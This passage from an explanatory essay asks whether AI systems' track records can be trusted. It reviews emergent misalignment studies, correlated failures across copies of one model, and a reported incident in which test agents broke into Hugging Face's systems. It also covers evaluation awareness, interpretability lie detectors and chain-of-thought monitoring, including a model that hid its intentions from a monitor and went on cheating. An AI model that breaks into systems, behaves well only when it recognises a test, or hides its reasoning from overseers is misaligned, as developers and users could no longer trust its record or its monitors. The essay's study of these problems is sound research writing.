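Yan and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 play the second player. Predictions calculated from the model's expectations had a correlation of 0.82 with the amounts it returned, but the same calculation with a flat prior reached 0.79, so knowing the model's expectations added little.

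Models whose expectations were closer to people's tended to give riskier answers in a separate safety test, so human-like expectations weren't a sign of safety either. But this was one of three comparisons, and the result could be due to chance (p = 0.039).

### A character learned from text

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, explain in *The Persona Selection Model* why AI assistants might resemble people. A language model is first trained to predict text, and to do this well it has to model the people and characters who appear in it. Developers then train the model to answer as a helpful assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, this second stage mainly refines one character, called the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the system behaves.

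Some odd behaviour fits this account. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's answer with words about hiding a secret goal, the model went on to say that the goal was to make paperclips, a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that training had rewarded such a goal, so the model probably got it from stories.

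The last example also shows why this account is only partly reassuring. A character learned from human writing can be human-like and still be bad, because that writing contains swindlers and murderous robots as well as kind babysitters.

The account also implies that training a model to give a certain kind of answer should make it more like the sort of person who would give that answer. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. That makes sense if training is evidence about a character, because someone who secretly puts flaws in a customer's code is more likely to be malicious than someone who writes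 flawed code for a class.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the measured rate of emergent misalignment depends on the questions asked. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but 6% on a wider set of 48.

Nadaf also looked for the mechanism inside one mid-sized model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The experiment had three main steps:

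1. Before any harmful training, the model read identical text twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious. The differences in its internal activity gave a pattern that represented who was speaking. Patterns from four unrelated subjects overlapped heavily.
2. After narrow training, 27.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. When Nadaf blocked the pattern throughout the training, none were. Blocking a random pattern of the same size made no difference.
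3. Adding the pattern to the original model, without any harmful training, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

The third step is good evidence that the pattern can cause broad misbehaviour. The second is harder to interpret because blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, and that alone may explain why it stayed well behaved.

Another of Nadaf's results fits the account poorly. Models trained on flawed code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for models trained on the same code presented as educational. If anything, this is the opposite of what Betley and colleagues found.

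Other researchers doubt that comparing models to people is the best approach. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues for explaining the effect through the training data and its relation to what the model had already learned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment was uneven across questions, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. The unevenness counts against the simplest version of the character account, in which the whole character turns bad at once, but it doesn't refute the account, because people also behave inconsistently.

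The comparison with people is least reassuring when a model is retrained. A babysitter who deliberately leaves a gate unlatched reveals the character she already had, and copying out bad advice for a week wouldn't make a kind babysitter admire dictators. But training a language model on a few thousand such examples can do something like this. After developers retrain a model, even for a narrow purpose, its users can't assume that its earlier track record still applies.

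### One track record for many copies

The records of a chatbot's copies can be combined into one track record, as with Waymo's cars, as long as developers don't change the model that all the copies run. If 10,000 copies each complete 1,000 similar tasks without a disaster, the rule of three puts the risk below about 3 in 10 million per task.

Copies of an AI system also share any faults. Suppose a bank could employ 1,000 human clerks or 1,000 copies of one AI system. A fraudster invents a new trick, and before anyone tries it, there is a 1% chance that any given clerk, human or AI, would fall for it. In the simplest case, the human clerks fall for tricks independently and the copies all respond alike.

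| | Human clerks | AI copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number deceived | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that none is deceived | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that all are deceived | practically zero | 1% |

A bank with human clerks will almost certainly lose some money to the trick and then learn about it. If copies of one AI system do the clerks' work instead, the bank will probably lose nothing, but it could lose money at every desk on the same morning.

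Copies of an AI system are also poor at checking one another. If two people each miss one error in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one error in a hundred will get past both. Two copies may miss exactly the same errors, in which case the second check adds nothing.

Copies of an AI system don't all behave identically, because they receive different instructions and meet different situations, but many can still fail together. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to work in isolation but had been exchanging messages, so the shared failure may have come partly from their training and partly from their influence on one another. A bank could not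 have relied on them as 1,200 separate safeguards.

### When the system recognises the test

Developers test a model before release to see how it behaves. Good results are less informative if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If the model behaves well because it recognises the test, its record is like that of a strategic defector, someone who cooperates until they can gain by defecting.

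Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests without doing anything harmful. By the rule of three, the risk of harm is below 0.1% per task. But if it recognised 90% of the tests and would have behaved well in those regardless, only 300 tests were informative, and the bound rises to 1%. The developers may not know how many of the tests the model recognised.

A model can behave differently under test without having a hidden plan. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on documents saying that it added notes called type hints to its code only during evaluations. After further training reinforced the habit, the model added type hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. Real models also learn from text about AI testing, which might encourage similar habits.

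In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well AI models could tell tests from ordinary use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate a test as more likely to be a test than an ordinary conversation 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

There is evidence that an AI model can behave differently when it recognises a test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, trained OpenAI's model o3 not to break rules secretly. The rate of secret rule-breaking in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But o3 also behaved better when it recognised a test, so the researchers couldn't rule out that recognising tests explained part of the improvement.

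By February 2026, the problem was limiting what outside testers could conclude. Anthropic reported that Apollo had found no extreme misbehaviour in early tests of Claude Opus 4.6, but that the model's outputs often mentioned that it was being tested. Apollo therefore thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without many more experiments.

Bad test results are still informative, because a model that causes harm even when it recognises a test is unlikely to be harmless elsewhere. Evaluation awareness also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. METR concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. They were aware of being scored, and this seems to have encouraged the attack.

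### Looking inside the system

Developers can also examine an AI system in ways that nobody can examine a babysitter. They can record every number it computes and run it a thousand times from the same starting point, changing one detail each time. Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers mean. Marks and colleagues cite work that found patterns of activity that appeared in a model when it read about people being secretive or sycophantic. When researchers added one of these patterns while the model was acting as the Assistant, the model showed the corresponding trait.

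This kind of experiment can help with evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that its ordinary results had made it look somewhat better behaved than it was.

Some researchers have built lie detectors that read a model's internal activity. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that theirs caught 95–99% of deceptive answers in their tests when set to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations. This is far better than a polygraph, but if lies are rare, most alarms could still be false. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, the detector would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive answers in a million. It would also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so only about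 one alarm in a hundred would be real.

Developers can follow up an alarm, for example by running the model again under different conditions. It is harder to know whether a detector that works on known examples of deception would also work on a kind that researchers hadn't thought of.

Researchers may be able to find a harmful pattern in a model without being able to remove it. After a model had become misaligned, Nadaf tried three ways of editing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but none removed the misalignment. In the most precise attempt, the harmful pattern formed again in the part of the model that the edit had cleared. Blocking the pattern during training worked, but it also kept the model from learning the behaviour the training was meant to teach.

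Anthropic's researchers are also unsure how much of a model their description covers. Marks and colleagues present two opposing views. In one, the language model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a character and has no aims of its own. In the other, the model has hidden aims and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them. The researchers leave open whether anything outside the Assistant has aims. If something does, developers who look only for the character's traits could conclude that the system is kind and miss what controls the character.

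Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read this more easily than the models' internal activity. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that a monitoring model caught far more cheating on programming tasks when it could read another model's reasoning than when it could see only that model's actions. People can explain their thinking too, but employers can't collect and search a written record of everything an employee considers.

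But the written reasoning can be incomplete. In another 2025 study, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet hints about the answers to questions. When the model used a hint, its reasoning mentioned this only about a quarter of the time. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also gave explanations that left out what had influenced them.

A model's reasoning can also be hard to understand. Carlsmith quotes passages from OpenAI's research on deception in which a model considers whether to cheat and keeps repeating phrases such as "they parted illusions". He thinks it is unclear what to make of them. A developer can read such a passage but can't interpret it, so the model remains partly opaque.

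Even readable reasoning protects people only if someone acts on it in time. METR's investigators studied the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face and could say something about their motives, but only after the agents had broken in.

If developers try to prevent the next attack by training models not to write down harmful plans, the models may just learn to hide them. When OpenAI's researchers penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating. Krueger's objection to a pleasant manner also applies to reasoning, because once developers reward a model for reasoning that looks honest, they learn less from it.
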